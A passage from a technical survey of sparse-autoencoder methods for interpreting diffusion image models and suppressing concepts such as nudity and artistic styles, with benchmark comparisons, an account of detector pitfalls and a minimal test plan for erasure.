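### Features at different denoising steps

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step denoising process. Using the features active at the first step, they could predict roughly where each object would end up, even though the model's own estimate of the final image shows nothing recognizable at that point. The predicted and actual outlines had an average intersection over union of about 26%.

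The team then changed the features during denoising. Early in the process, they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the image, but adding a style feature changed the composition without producing the style. In the middle, adding a style feature produced the style, but they could no longer move objects. One attempt to place a book in the top-left corner at this stage turned a teacup there into a book. Near the end, both kinds of change affected only fine texture. An artist's style might therefore be easiest to suppress in the middle of the process.

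Early edits had to be very strong, which the team attributes partly to the skip connections around the bottleneck. A practical disadvantage of separate SAEs is that their feature numbers don't correspond, so the team had to match features across steps by comparing the names of the objects each feature responds to.

### Dead features in FLUX

The standard recipe failed on FLUX.1-schnell, the version of FLUX that can generate an image in one step. When Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on its residual stream, more than 99% of the features were dead, with or without the extra loss term. Fewer than 1,000 features remained alive, yet the SAEs explained over 60% of the variance in the activations.

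A few dozen directions account for most of the variance in FLUX's activations, so an SAE can get a good score by reconstructing only those. Whitening fixed this by rescaling the activations so that every direction varies equally, which reduced dead features to below 30%. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation worked about as well.

The resulting features could steer images, but the effect could depend on the prompt. A feature for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". Steering at every step caused visible artifacts, so in its examples the team steered only the first five of seven steps. Subtracting a feature worked in some cases, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts. This is weak evidence that suppression works in FLUX, although these were early trials on one layer and the team was not trying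 to remove harmful content.

### Dictionaries that follow the whole process

Using a single SAE for all denoising steps would keep its feature numbers consistent. *TIDE* does this for diffusion transformers by giving a shared SAE the current step as an input. The SAE's features range from three-dimensional structure to object classes, and can be used to edit images and transfer styles. But the SAE still encodes each step separately, so it doesn't describe how a feature develops across steps.

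*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the SAE the activations at one image position from six points in the denoising process, joined into one long vector. Each feature then covers the entire process. But most of what an activation contains was already there at the previous point, so an ordinary SAE would use its features to describe the same content repeatedly.

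Their solution is to predict each activation from the one before it and keep only what the prediction misses:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose a rifle takes shape between the third and fourth points and then stays. The ordinary activations represent it at the fourth, fifth and sixth points, but the remainders $r_i$ should represent it only at the fourth, because the prediction accounts for it afterwards. The SAE can then use one feature to record when the rifle appeared.

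On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 59% of the new SAE's features had at least three-fifths of their squared change in a single interval, compared with 37% for an SAE trained on the ordinary activations. The team also switched the prompt partway through generation and could identify when the switch happened from the few features that changed most. The new SAE was more precise about timing but explained less of the variance in the original activations, 47% compared with 58% for the ordinary SAE. Both figures are low for a safeguard, because a harmful concept could lie in the variance that the features don't capture.

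### Naming a feature

Training produces numbered features without names. The most common way to name a feature is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. Shabalin and colleagues automated this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model. They had the model generate a description from images with the active areas painted blue, then scored the description by having the model classify other images, one at a time, as fitting it or not.

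SAE features scored higher than neurons overall, but the scores don't reflect important differences in what features capture. The team also tested ITDA, which builds its dictionary from actual activations instead of learning one. ITDA's features scored about as well as the SAE's, but they mostly captured colors, textures and regions, while the SAE's captured objects such as hats and faces. This difference matters to an operator who wants to remove an object.

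Tinaz and colleagues name features using object detection and segmentation instead of written descriptions. They run both on 40,000 generated images and give a feature an object's name if the feature's map overlaps the object's outline by more than 50%. This method scales well and ties each name to a location. However, it suits things with clear outlines, and the team still had to choose style features by inspecting images by eye.

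A safety team has the opposite task. It already has a name, such as "nudity", and needs the feature.

### D-Scope

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made features searchable by text and tested how well the features they found could steer an image. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs cover every combination of the two models, five layers, three ways of enforcing sparsity (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the input. Each has 18,432 features.

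The table shows some of the TopK SAEs for Nitro-1-PixArt. "In use" is the share of features active during the last 256,000 training vectors. "Enough examples" is the share of 184 sampled features active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. The second share can exceed the first because it draws on more images.

| Layer | Initial offset $b$ | Variance explained | In use | Enough examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
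| 2 | Zero | 99.97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | Average activation | 99.97% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 14 | Zero | 97.2% | 65.5% | 39.7% |
| 14 | Average activation | 97.3% | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| 26 | Zero | 94.3% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| 26 | Average activation | 94.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The SAEs with the best reconstruction have the least useful dictionaries. At layer 2, one SAE explained almost all the variance, but over 98% of its features were idle. Starting the offset at the average activation instead of zero increased the share of features in use in every comparison and had no downside. In benchmarks of language-model SAEs, better reconstruction also did not reliably make features more useful.

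To find a feature from a text query, D-Scope first builds an index.

1. It runs the SAE on 10,000 generated images and finds the position in each image where a given feature is strongest.
2. It keeps the 64 images with the highest values and cuts out a small patch around each position. A feature that is active in fewer than 64 images does not enter the index.
3. SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, converts the patches into vectors. Their average, weighted by the feature's strength in each patch, represents the feature.
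4. For a query such as "red dress", the method picks the feature whose average is closest to the text's vector.

The fourth step often picks a feature for dresses rather than for redness, so the team also tried a contrastive query, which subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching. At every denoising step, they steer the image by adding the chosen feature's direction at the positions the dress occupies.

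They tested this on 100 changes in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. The changes involve color, material, pattern, appearance and physical state, such as opening an umbrella. In half the contexts the prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies a different one from the desired change. The score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the query. For comparison, they also computed a direction from the activations of an image generated with the desired change already in the prompt, which a user would not normally have.

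With contrastive queries, a single feature from the best dictionary achieved 86% of that direction's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt and 86% on SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint derives from. The averages over all 15 dictionaries tested on each model were 79%, 69% and 82%. Contrastive queries beat direct ones in all 45 comparisons. Colors and patterns were easier to change than physical states.

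These figures are probably optimistic. For both the features and the comparison direction, the team tried ten strengths in every case and kept the one with the highest score. They also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature and the strength and to score the result, so any quirk in how it matches images to text would favor the method. On SANA-Sprint, the best dictionary produced a bigger gain than the comparison direction but changed the rest of the image slightly more, with an LPIPS of 0.166 against 0.147.

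Xu and colleagues also used single features to suppress ten artistic styles, adapting the selection rule of SAeUron, an erasure method based on SAEs. They chose the SAE that suppressed styles most while keeping accuracy on other styles and on objects above 90%. A classifier no longer recognized the target style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's images and 44.0% of Nitro's, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when they suppressed the wrong style's feature. Results varied so widely that success with one style or model did not reliably predict success with another. Suppression worked on 100% of SANA-Sprint's mosaic images but only 2.5% of its neon-line images, while on Nitro it worked on 32.5% of mosaic images and 90% of neon-line images.

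Their most direct safety result is about detection. Using 77 labeled images from SANA-Sprint, they searched all 18,432 features for the one that best separated nude from non-nude pictures. They then tested it on 118 new images with different scenes. The feature scored a randomly chosen nude image higher than a randomly chosen non-nude one 98% of the time, even though the non-nude images included swimwear and bare limbs. Only 35 of the test images were nude, and the team did not test whether suppressing the feature removes nudity.

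They found this feature with labels rather than with a text query. The index could easily miss a rarer harmful concept, since a feature has to be active in 64 of 10,000 images made from ordinary captions to be included. A feature for severed limbs, for example, might exist in the dictionary but never appear in a search.

### Using labels to align features with concepts

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASL* that interpreting a feature from the images that activate it most strongly works poorly because visual attributes occur together. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes, so it is unclear which feature represents the smile. They train an ordinary SAE on the U-Net bottleneck, freeze it, and then learn which features matter for a concept the user names.

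For each concept, the method trains a linear layer to convert the feature strengths into a change to the activation. Training uses 1,000 real images, and CLIP measures whether each edited image has moved from the original description toward the target one. The method then assigns the features with the largest weights in this layer to the concept.

The team measures success by the Editing Precision Ratio, which divides the average change in the target attribute by the average change in all other attributes. For smiling, CASL scored 4.47, against 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods. Its lead was much smaller for youth (1.82 against 1.69), beards (2.16 against 2.06) and big noses (1.06 against 1.04). The big-nose edits changed other attributes about as much as the nose, on average. Scores also varied widely between images.

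CASL's tests used models that generate only faces, churches or animals, without text prompts. The tests only added or altered attributes, so they don't show whether the same features could remove one.

### Tracing how features feed one another

An SAE shows which features are present at one layer but not how earlier layers produced them. If a "nudity" feature in a late block depends on several earlier features, intervening on those may be more effective. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces these connections in FLUX.1-schnell.

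They replace the SAE with a transcoder, which predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. Both use a similar dictionary of sparse features, but the transcoder lets researchers follow a feature through the layer. They trained 32 transcoders, two for each of FLUX's first 16 blocks, with one for text tokens and one for image tokens. Each transcoder also received the denoising step as an input. Without this input, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

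For one prompt and one step, the method holds the attention weights and the scaling of each layer fixed. The connections between features are then linear, so the contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later one is

$$A_i = z_i\,(g \odot m)^{\top} f_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's strength and $f_i$ is its direction. The gradient $g$ measures how much the later feature responds to a change at that point, and $m$ is a set of fixed multipliers that FLUX applies to the layer's output. A feature contributes a lot if it is strong and the later feature responds to its direction. The graph also includes an error term for the contribution of whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

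Mazur and colleagues used the graphs to choose which features to change. Annotators then judged the images without knowing which came from an intervention. Changing features chosen from a graph overcame the model's bias toward an object's usual color better than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time.

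The method is still a research tool. Each graph explains one feature at one position and step, not a whole image, and takes about 40 minutes to build on an H100, a high-end data-center GPU. The graphs leave out FLUX's last 41 blocks. The team inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find its case studies, so the case studies show what the method can reveal but don't measure how often it succeeds.

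### Checking whether a concept is missing

If an SAE's dictionary lacks a feature for a concept, editing its features can't remove that concept. Editing usually adds only the difference between the decoded features before and after the change, so anything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

An operator can check for this by training two linear classifiers to recognize the concept, one on the original activations and one on the SAE's feature strengths. If only the activation classifier succeeds on new images, the layer contains the concept but the SAE's features don't capture it. If both fail, the operator should try another layer or step. If the feature classifier succeeds but needs dozens of features, the SAE has split the concept among them, and suppressing one will leave much of the concept intact.

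*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) also trains both kinds of classifier, on SDXL Turbo, but uses them to choose which features to edit and how strongly. Segmentation masks mark the positions that show the concept. The method looks for the smallest set of features, up to 64, whose classifier is at least 95% as accurate as one that uses every feature. It then finds the weakest edit that leaves a classifier on the original activations detecting the concept in at most 5% of the positions where it did before. If even the strongest edit fails this test, the concept is probably also represented outside the chosen features. Passing is less conclusive, because later blocks can restore the concept.

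A concept may also be missing because the SAE's training data rarely included it. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared real photographs with images that four models generated from the same captions. Its SAE has 32,000 features and was applied to finished pictures through DINOv2, an image-recognition model, rather than to the denoising network. The comparison showed that the models underproduce some ordinary things, including bird feeders and DVDs, so an SAE trained on such a model's own images would get few examples of them. The same problem could affect violence or nudity if the training captions seldom mention them, so a safety team should include prompts for the concepts it wants to control.

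### Whether retraining gives the same features

Research on language models has found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features. Whether this also happens in image models is largely an open question. Xu and colleagues, who cite that research, trained each of their 150 SAEs only once, so their comparison can't separate the effect of a setting from chance.

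The successful transfers from SDXL Turbo to SDXL, and from SANA-Sprint to SANA, also don't show whether separately trained SAEs learn the same nudity feature, because each transfer applied one trained dictionary to a related model. A direct test would train several SAEs that differ only in their random start, look for the nudity feature in each, and compare the features' directions and effects on images. Until someone does this, an operator who retrains an SAE has to find the nudity feature again and repeat every test of it.

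## Measuring whether the right concept was removed, and only that one

After suppressing a feature or editing a layer, researchers have to show that the target concept is gone and that the model can still draw everything else. Most rely on automatic detectors and image statistics, and the result can depend heavily on which ones they use. On one set of FLUX images, one detector found nudity in 68% and another in less than 12%. A team should choose its tests before it intervenes, so that it can't pick the ones that give the best results afterwards.

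### Accuracy on the target and on other concepts

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a widely used test of removal in *UnlearnCanvas*. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, converted every photograph into 60 artistic styles, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. They also trained classifiers to recognize the object and the style. The style classifier correctly identifies the style of 98% of the images the fine-tuned model generates, compared with 57% in a similar test based on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings.

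Suppose the target is "dogs". The benchmark gives three main scores:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from dog prompts that the classifier does not label as dogs.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images of other objects, such as cats, that it labels correctly.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share of images whose style it labels correctly.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on the 20 objects. The table shows five of them and a hypothetical model with nothing removed that draws everything correctly. SEOT removes unwanted content from the text embedding, and SalUn retrains only the weights most relevant to the target, as measured by gradients.

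| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 56.11 |
| ESD | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 64.05 |
| Nothing removed (hypothetical) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.67 |
| SEOT | 23.25 | 95.57 | 82.71 | 67.18 |
| SAeUron | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |

UCE's average is (94.31 + 39.35 + 34.67) / 3 = 56.11. It removes the target most reliably of the five methods, but the classifier recognizes only about a third of the styles afterwards. SAeUron, which uses an SAE, is much more balanced. SalUn does even better without a dictionary of features, so a precise result on this test does not require an SAE.

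The average is a poor guide to safety because two of its three parts measure preservation. An unmodified model would score higher than both UCE and ESD. SEOT scores slightly higher than an unmodified model, although the target is still recognizable in 77% of its images. Even SalUn leaves the target in 13% of images, more than twice UCE's 6%, so SalUn could be unsuitable for a company that must almost never show the target.

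The ranking also depends on the type of concept removed. SalUn has a large lead over ESD on objects, but on artistic styles ESD averages 91.2 and SalUn 90.6.

Unlearning accuracy doesn't measure what replaces the target either. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues used ESD to remove objects, the images often had no clear object, only shapes resembling waves or foliage. The classifier labeled most of them "Sea" or "Trees", so they counted as successful removals. SAeUron's score has a similar problem, since Cassano and colleagues found visible artifacts in 57% of its treated images.

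### FID, LPIPS and CLIP score

Three other measures cover the general condition of the images. FID compares two collections, often generated images and real photographs. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a vector, and the formula compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets of vectors:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

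The covariances describe how much the numbers in the vectors vary and how they vary together.

LPIPS compares two images, usually made from the same prompt and noise, one before an intervention and one after. It runs both through a recognition network and adds up the differences between their activations, so identical images score 0. A high score shows that the image changed but not that it got worse. For example, if a dog now faces left instead of right, LPIPS rises even if the image quality is the same.

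The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. Even on the same scale, scores are hard to compare across papers. Cassano and colleagues report 31.3 for untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4, while *VisualErase* (2026), which introduces an erasure method trained on pairs of images with and without the target, reports 26.6 for the same model. Different versions of CLIP may explain the gap.

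FID and the average CLIP score can reveal widespread damage. In *VisualErase*, removing nudity with SalUn raised FID from 14.0 to 31.1, the worst of nine methods, and gave the lowest CLIP score. SalUn's precision on UnlearnCanvas objects evidently did not carry over to nudity.

Average CLIP scores are not very sensitive to the loss of a single concept. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test captions mention umbrellas, and an edit meant to remove rifles also ruins every umbrella, lowering those ten scores from 31 to 16. The average over all 1,000 captions falls by only 0.15.

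### Counting body parts on I2P

The usual test for nudity uses the I2P prompts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) collected these 4,703 prompts by searching Lexica, a website of generated images and their prompts, for keywords in seven categories of harm, including sexual content, violence and illegal activity. Researchers generate an image from each prompt and count the exposed body parts that NudeNet detects.

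NudeNet gives every detected body part a label and a confidence score. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) follows a common rule of counting detections with a confidence of at least 0.6 in nine classes: female and male breasts, female and male genitals, buttocks, the anus, feet, armpits and bellies.

Cassano and colleagues report 743 detections for untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4. Just over half of them (381) are armpits, bellies and feet. One image can contain several detections, so at most 16% of the images have any, and the test therefore depends on a small part of the prompt set.

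*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) and the CASteer paper both report 646 detections for the same untreated model. The difference of 97 between the two baselines is larger than the total number of detections that remain with the best methods. Both baselines appear in comparisons that give UCE exactly 182 detections, which suggests that some papers copy earlier results instead of rerunning every method.

A falling total can even conceal an increase in explicit content. *ScaleErasure* (2026) applied UCE to an autoregressive image model, which builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise:

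| | Armpits | Bellies | Feet | Male breasts | Female breasts | Buttocks | Genitals and anus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 485 | 195 | 31 | 28 | 283 | 17 | 3 | 1,042 |
| UCE | 104 | 162 | 22 | 13 | 303 | 19 | 23 | 646 |

Total detections fell by 38%, mostly because of fewer armpit detections. But detections of female breasts, buttocks, genitals and the anus rose from 303 to 345, so reporting only the total would have made this look like a partial success.

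For other kinds of harm, researchers often use Q16, a CLIP-based classifier of inappropriate images. *SHIFT* follows a common protocol that counts an I2P image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or NudeNet finds any of the nine body parts. An image can therefore count as inappropriate just because it shows bare feet, even in a category such as illegal activity.

### How detectors mislead

Nudity detectors most often err by flagging harmless skin. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested an erasure method that retrains only the text encoder. After they applied it to FLUX.1-dev, NudeNet still flagged 48% of the images generated from one set of adversarial prompts. The flagged examples they examined showed clothed people with visible shoulders, midriffs or upper chests. They then rated the same images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge images against a safety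 policy. The table shows the percentage that each detector flagged.

| Prompt set | Untreated, NudeNet | Untreated, LlavaGuard | Treated, NudeNet | Treated, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 0.3 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 16.5 |
| P4D | 58.7 | 20.7 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

On Ring-A-Bell, the treatment reduced the number of flagged images by a third according to NudeNet and by about two thirds according to LlavaGuard. The team did not have people label the full set, so LlavaGuard may have missed some nudity. The comparison of attention head vectors with six other methods on FLUX also used NudeNet, and some of the remaining detections there may be false too.

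*VisualErase* shows a similar gap on Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from an attack on the treated model, while a stricter test found recognizable explicit anatomy in none. NudeNet's false alarms included male torsos, blurred patches, armor and puppets. The stricter test combines NudeNet's confidence with LlavaGuard's answers to two questions. On 83 labeled images, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed explicit anatomy, so some of the 118 images may still show it.

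Raising NudeNet's threshold is a simpler remedy, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 for this reason. It also warns that a low flag rate does not show that the images still depict the requested scene.

Ruined images create the opposite error. In tests of celebrity removal, an image without a detectable face counts as a success because nobody can be recognized in it. Farashah and colleagues found a face in only 66% to 74% of ESD's images of erased celebrities, compared with at least 96.8% for their own method, so part of ESD's apparent success came from failing to draw a face.

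Detectors can also respond to a texture or a setting instead of the object. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to bring erased concepts back, and some of the images their detector labeled as cats showed cat fur but no cat. Similarly, *VisualErase* reports that the classifier for tench, a freshwater fish, often labels fishing scenes and other fish as tench, so the paper gives no detailed scores for that target.

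Even with a good detector, testing one image per prompt can rank methods in the wrong order. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) counted the nude images that models generated from 200 prompts. Receler produced 7 and ESD produced 9 with one starting noise per prompt, but with 20 per prompt, Receler produced 251 out of 4,000 images and ESD produced 212. The paper also uses NudeNet to guide its own training but a different detector for its main results. This is sensible because a model trained against a detector can learn to avoid whatever that detector flags while still producing some nudity.

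### Indirect descriptions and similar concepts

A model with the concept "dog" erased may fail to draw a dog when the prompt contains the word but still draw one from a description. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested this with five erasure methods and 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and harmful content. One prompt for a dog begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". Four English speakers, choosing from five options, matched a sample of the paper's long descriptions to the right concept 93% of the time.

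The benchmark also measures preservation separately for random other objects and for similar ones, such as a motorbike after a bicycle is removed. The table gives the object results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three methods, including MACE, which is designed to erase many concepts at once. The two removal columns show the percentage of images without the target, and the next two show how often the model could still draw other objects.

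| Method | Target absent, named | Target absent, long description | Random objects kept | Similar objects kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5.7 | 23.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 42.9 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 34.8 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 86.0 | 34.6 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 43.9 |

The other rows need to be compared with the untreated row, because the original model misses 23% of objects when the prompt gives only a long description. MACE reduces appearances of the target from 94.3% to 1.4% of images when the prompt names it, but only from 76.8% to 29.5% when the prompt describes it. For celebrities, the original model already fails on 92.5% of long descriptions, so high removal scores there are almost no evidence of erasure.

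The results for harmful content are worse. When the prompts were long descriptions, detectors found harmful content in 39% of the untreated model's images and in 29% to 35% of images made after treatment with the four methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions and was told to keep them subtle and safe, so some of the flagged images may be harmless. Still, there is little evidence that the methods did more than break the link between certain words and the harmful content.

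Erasing an object damaged similar objects at least three times as much as random ones. ESD lost about 20 percentage points on similar objects and 7 on random ones. After apples were erased, models edited with ESD, UCE or MACE tended to respond to a request for an orange with an orange-colored picture without the fruit. The pattern did not hold for brand logos, where logos similar to the target were damaged about as much as random ones.

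FID did not detect this damage. ESD's score improved from 42.9 to 34.8 even as the model became less able to draw similar objects. FID measures how closely the images as a group resemble a set of photographs, not whether each image matches its prompt.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues found even worse damage when the target was one object in one style, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh. ESD removed the combination in 91% of images, but other objects in the same style survived in only 5%, and the same object in other styles survived in only 15%. Accuracy on unrelated prompts was still 84%, so a test limited to those prompts would have missed nearly all of the damage. Damage can also build up when an operator removes several concepts one after another. In the same study, UCE's average accuracy on other concepts fell from 81% to 29% after the second of six styles.

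The two benchmarks give different estimates of how much UCE damages other objects. It keeps 93% of random objects in EMMA but only 39% of other objects in UnlearnCanvas. Differences in base models, prompts and replacement concepts may all contribute to the gap, so an operator can't rely on a published score for a different setup.

Wei and colleagues also checked their object classifier against human labels, and its overlap with them averaged 0.97 on the original model's images but 0.68 on images from three edited models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the original model's images came only from prompts that named the concept, while the edited models' images came partly from indirect descriptions. But this classifier was the best of the three they tried, and the overlap for a general vision-language model fell from 1.00 to 0.37. High accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weak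 evidence that a detector will work on images from edited models.

### A minimum test plan

An operator who wants to test an intervention before using it should do at least the following.

1. Write down what counts as the target, which detector and threshold to use, and how much damage is acceptable. For nudity, report explicit body parts separately from feet, armpits and bellies. Use a detector that played no part in training the intervention or choosing its settings.

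2. Keep some scenes out of development. Shi and colleagues divide each concept's prompts into five groups of scenes, using three to find a direction, one to set its strength and one for the final test. The final prompts should include descriptions that never name the target, and each prompt should have many starting noises. Even zero failures in 200 independent images is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%.

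3. Test benign prompts close to the target and report them separately from unrelated ones. For nudity, these could include a swimmer in a lake or a ballet dancer in a leotard, both of which resemble the safe training prompts that Farashah and colleagues used. For rifles, they could include unarmed soldiers, umbrellas and walking sticks. Run the untreated model on the same prompts to see what it could draw in the first place.

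4. Repeat the intervention with random directions of the same size at the same layers. If they lower the detection rate just as much, the intervention may simply be damaging the image. Shi and colleagues used this control while trying to restore erased concepts. In one model from which bicycles had been erased, their chosen direction made the detector find a bicycle in 81% of images, but a random direction did so in 44%.

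5. Have people judge a sample without knowing which model made each image. For *SHIFT*, two annotators did this for 120 images per concept. They should answer separately whether the target is visible and whether the rest of the requested scene is there, so that a gray blur doesn't pass as a successful removal.

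## Suppressing a concept through sparse autoencoder features

An operator who has found an SAE feature for a harmful concept can weaken that feature while the model generates an image. Methods that do this leave very little detectable nudity and don't change the model's weights. But they usually push the feature far below zero, which often damages the image. Cassano and colleagues got cleaner images by using the same features only to locate the concept and removing it another way.

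### How SAeUron chooses and scales features

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) introduced the procedure that several later methods build on. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the objects and styles of UnlearnCanvas. To decide where to attach an SAE, they bypassed the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time and looked at what the image lost. Bypassing one block damaged objects the most, and bypassing another removed almost all of the style. They trained one SAE on each of these two blocks, using activations from all 50 denoising steps.

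Removing an object such as dogs then takes four steps.

1. Collect activations while the model generates images from 80 prompts for each of the 20 objects, and convert them into feature strengths with the SAE.
2. Score each feature by its share of all feature activity in images with dogs, minus its share in images without them.
3. Discard features that are never active or are among the 1% most often active, and select the highest-scoring ones that remain.
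4. During generation, multiply the selected features by a negative number wherever they are stronger than their overall average. Leave the other features alone, along with the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct.

The score for feature $i$ is

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{with}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{without}}}$$

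where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength and the sums run over all features. Suppose the averages add up to 100 in both sets of images. A feature that contributes 6 of the 100 with dogs and 1 of the 100 without them scores $0.06 - 0.01 = 0.05$. A feature that contributes 10 in both sets scores 0. It is more active, but it doesn't distinguish dogs from anything else.

The method computes these scores separately at each denoising step, so it can select different features early and late. For dogs, the selected features often correspond to parts such as ears or paws. An operator can check where these features are active before deciding whether to suppress them, which most methods that retrain the model do not allow.

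The fourth step replaces a selected feature's strength $f_i$ with

$$f_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i^{\text{with}} f_i$$

where $\gamma$ is the negative multiplier. Cywiński and Deja used one feature and a multiplier of −1 for every style. Objects needed between 1 and 30 features and multipliers from −5 to −30, which the team tuned separately for each object.

These multipliers can change an activation a lot. Suppose a dog feature has a strength of 2 at one position and an average of 0.5 in images with dogs. The multiplier for dogs is −20, so the feature's new strength is $-20 \times 0.5 \times 2 = -20$. Setting the strength to 0 would remove the feature's contribution. Reflecting it, as CASteer does with a concept direction, would set the strength to −2, so SAeUron goes ten times as far below zero in this example.

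### What SAeUron removes and what it misses

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 ordinary captions plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 18, compared with 28 for the best competing method tested. The more explicit categories also dropped sharply, with detections of female breasts, genitals and buttocks falling from 320 to 8. On ordinary captions, FID rose slightly, from 14.0 to 14.4.

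To suppress nudity, the method in *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used the 205 highest-scoring features, about 1% of the dictionary and far more than it used for any object. An operator can inspect 205 features, but they no longer act as a simple switch for one concept.

SAeUron had little effect on less visual kinds of harm. When Cywiński and Deja tested it on the rest of I2P, the share of images that the Q16 detector flagged as inappropriate fell only from 46.9% to 44.6%. The share rose for hate, from 44.2% to 45.4%, and for harassment, from 37.5% to 40.7%. UCE reduced the overall share to 33.5%. Cywiński and Deja explain that SAeUron's features represent visual parts, such as a cat's whiskers, so the method works for nudity or blood but not for an abstract idea like harassment.

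Similar concepts also interfere with each other. Removing dogs damaged pictures of cats, partly because the scoring selected the same feature for both animals during the first ten denoising steps. That feature was active on their heads. At later steps, the selected features were mostly specific to one animal.

The training data limits what the method can remove. An SAE trained on only half of the 50 styles removed those styles in 99.8% of images but the other styles in only 51%. An operator therefore can't assume that an existing SAE will work on a harmful concept absent from its training data. An SAE trained on all 50 styles, however, could suppress 49 of them at once and still preserve the remaining one in about 97% of images.

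### One labeled feature per concept

An SAE often splits a concept among several features, so an operator has to find how many features to suppress as well as the right multiplier. SAEmnesia avoids this by training the SAE to use one feature per concept.

Cassano and colleagues start with an ordinary SAE and assign each object or style to its highest-scoring feature. They then continue training the SAE with labels taken from the prompts. One added loss term encourages the assigned feature to be active when its concept is in the prompt, and another discourages object and style features from being active together. For flowers, the highest score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, making the assigned feature a much clearer sign of the concept.

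SAEmnesia takes less computation to tune than SAeUron. SAeUron's search covers 7 multipliers and up to 30 features, or 210 combinations per object, while SAEmnesia's covers only the 7 multipliers. SAEmnesia's average multiplier for objects is also smaller in magnitude, at −6.6 compared with −21.25.

The gain in precision is less certain. SAEmnesia's average UnlearnCanvas score for objects is 91.5, which is 9.2 points higher than the average its team got when they reran SAeUron. But the scores Cywiński and Deja published for SAeUron average 90.0, which reduces the lead to 1.5 points. The two sets of SAeUron results differ so much that the 9.2-point lead is weak evidence of an improvement.

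The benefit seems larger when several objects are removed. After both methods had suppressed nine objects, removal accuracy was 92.4% for SAEmnesia and 64% for SAeUron. Both had also done considerable damage, with average accuracy on what should have remained at 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron.

Suppressing one feature for nudity left 47 nudity detections on I2P, more than SAeUron's 18, while suppressing two features left 9. The team thinks two were necessary because the training data had separate prompts for naked men and naked women. Suppressing two features needed a multiplier of −600, compared with −49 for one.

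Labels did not fully separate similar concepts either. In the main version of SAEmnesia, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at ten denoising steps, as many as in SAeUron. The loss term that keeps features apart applies between objects and styles, but not between different objects.

### Training features to keep concepts apart

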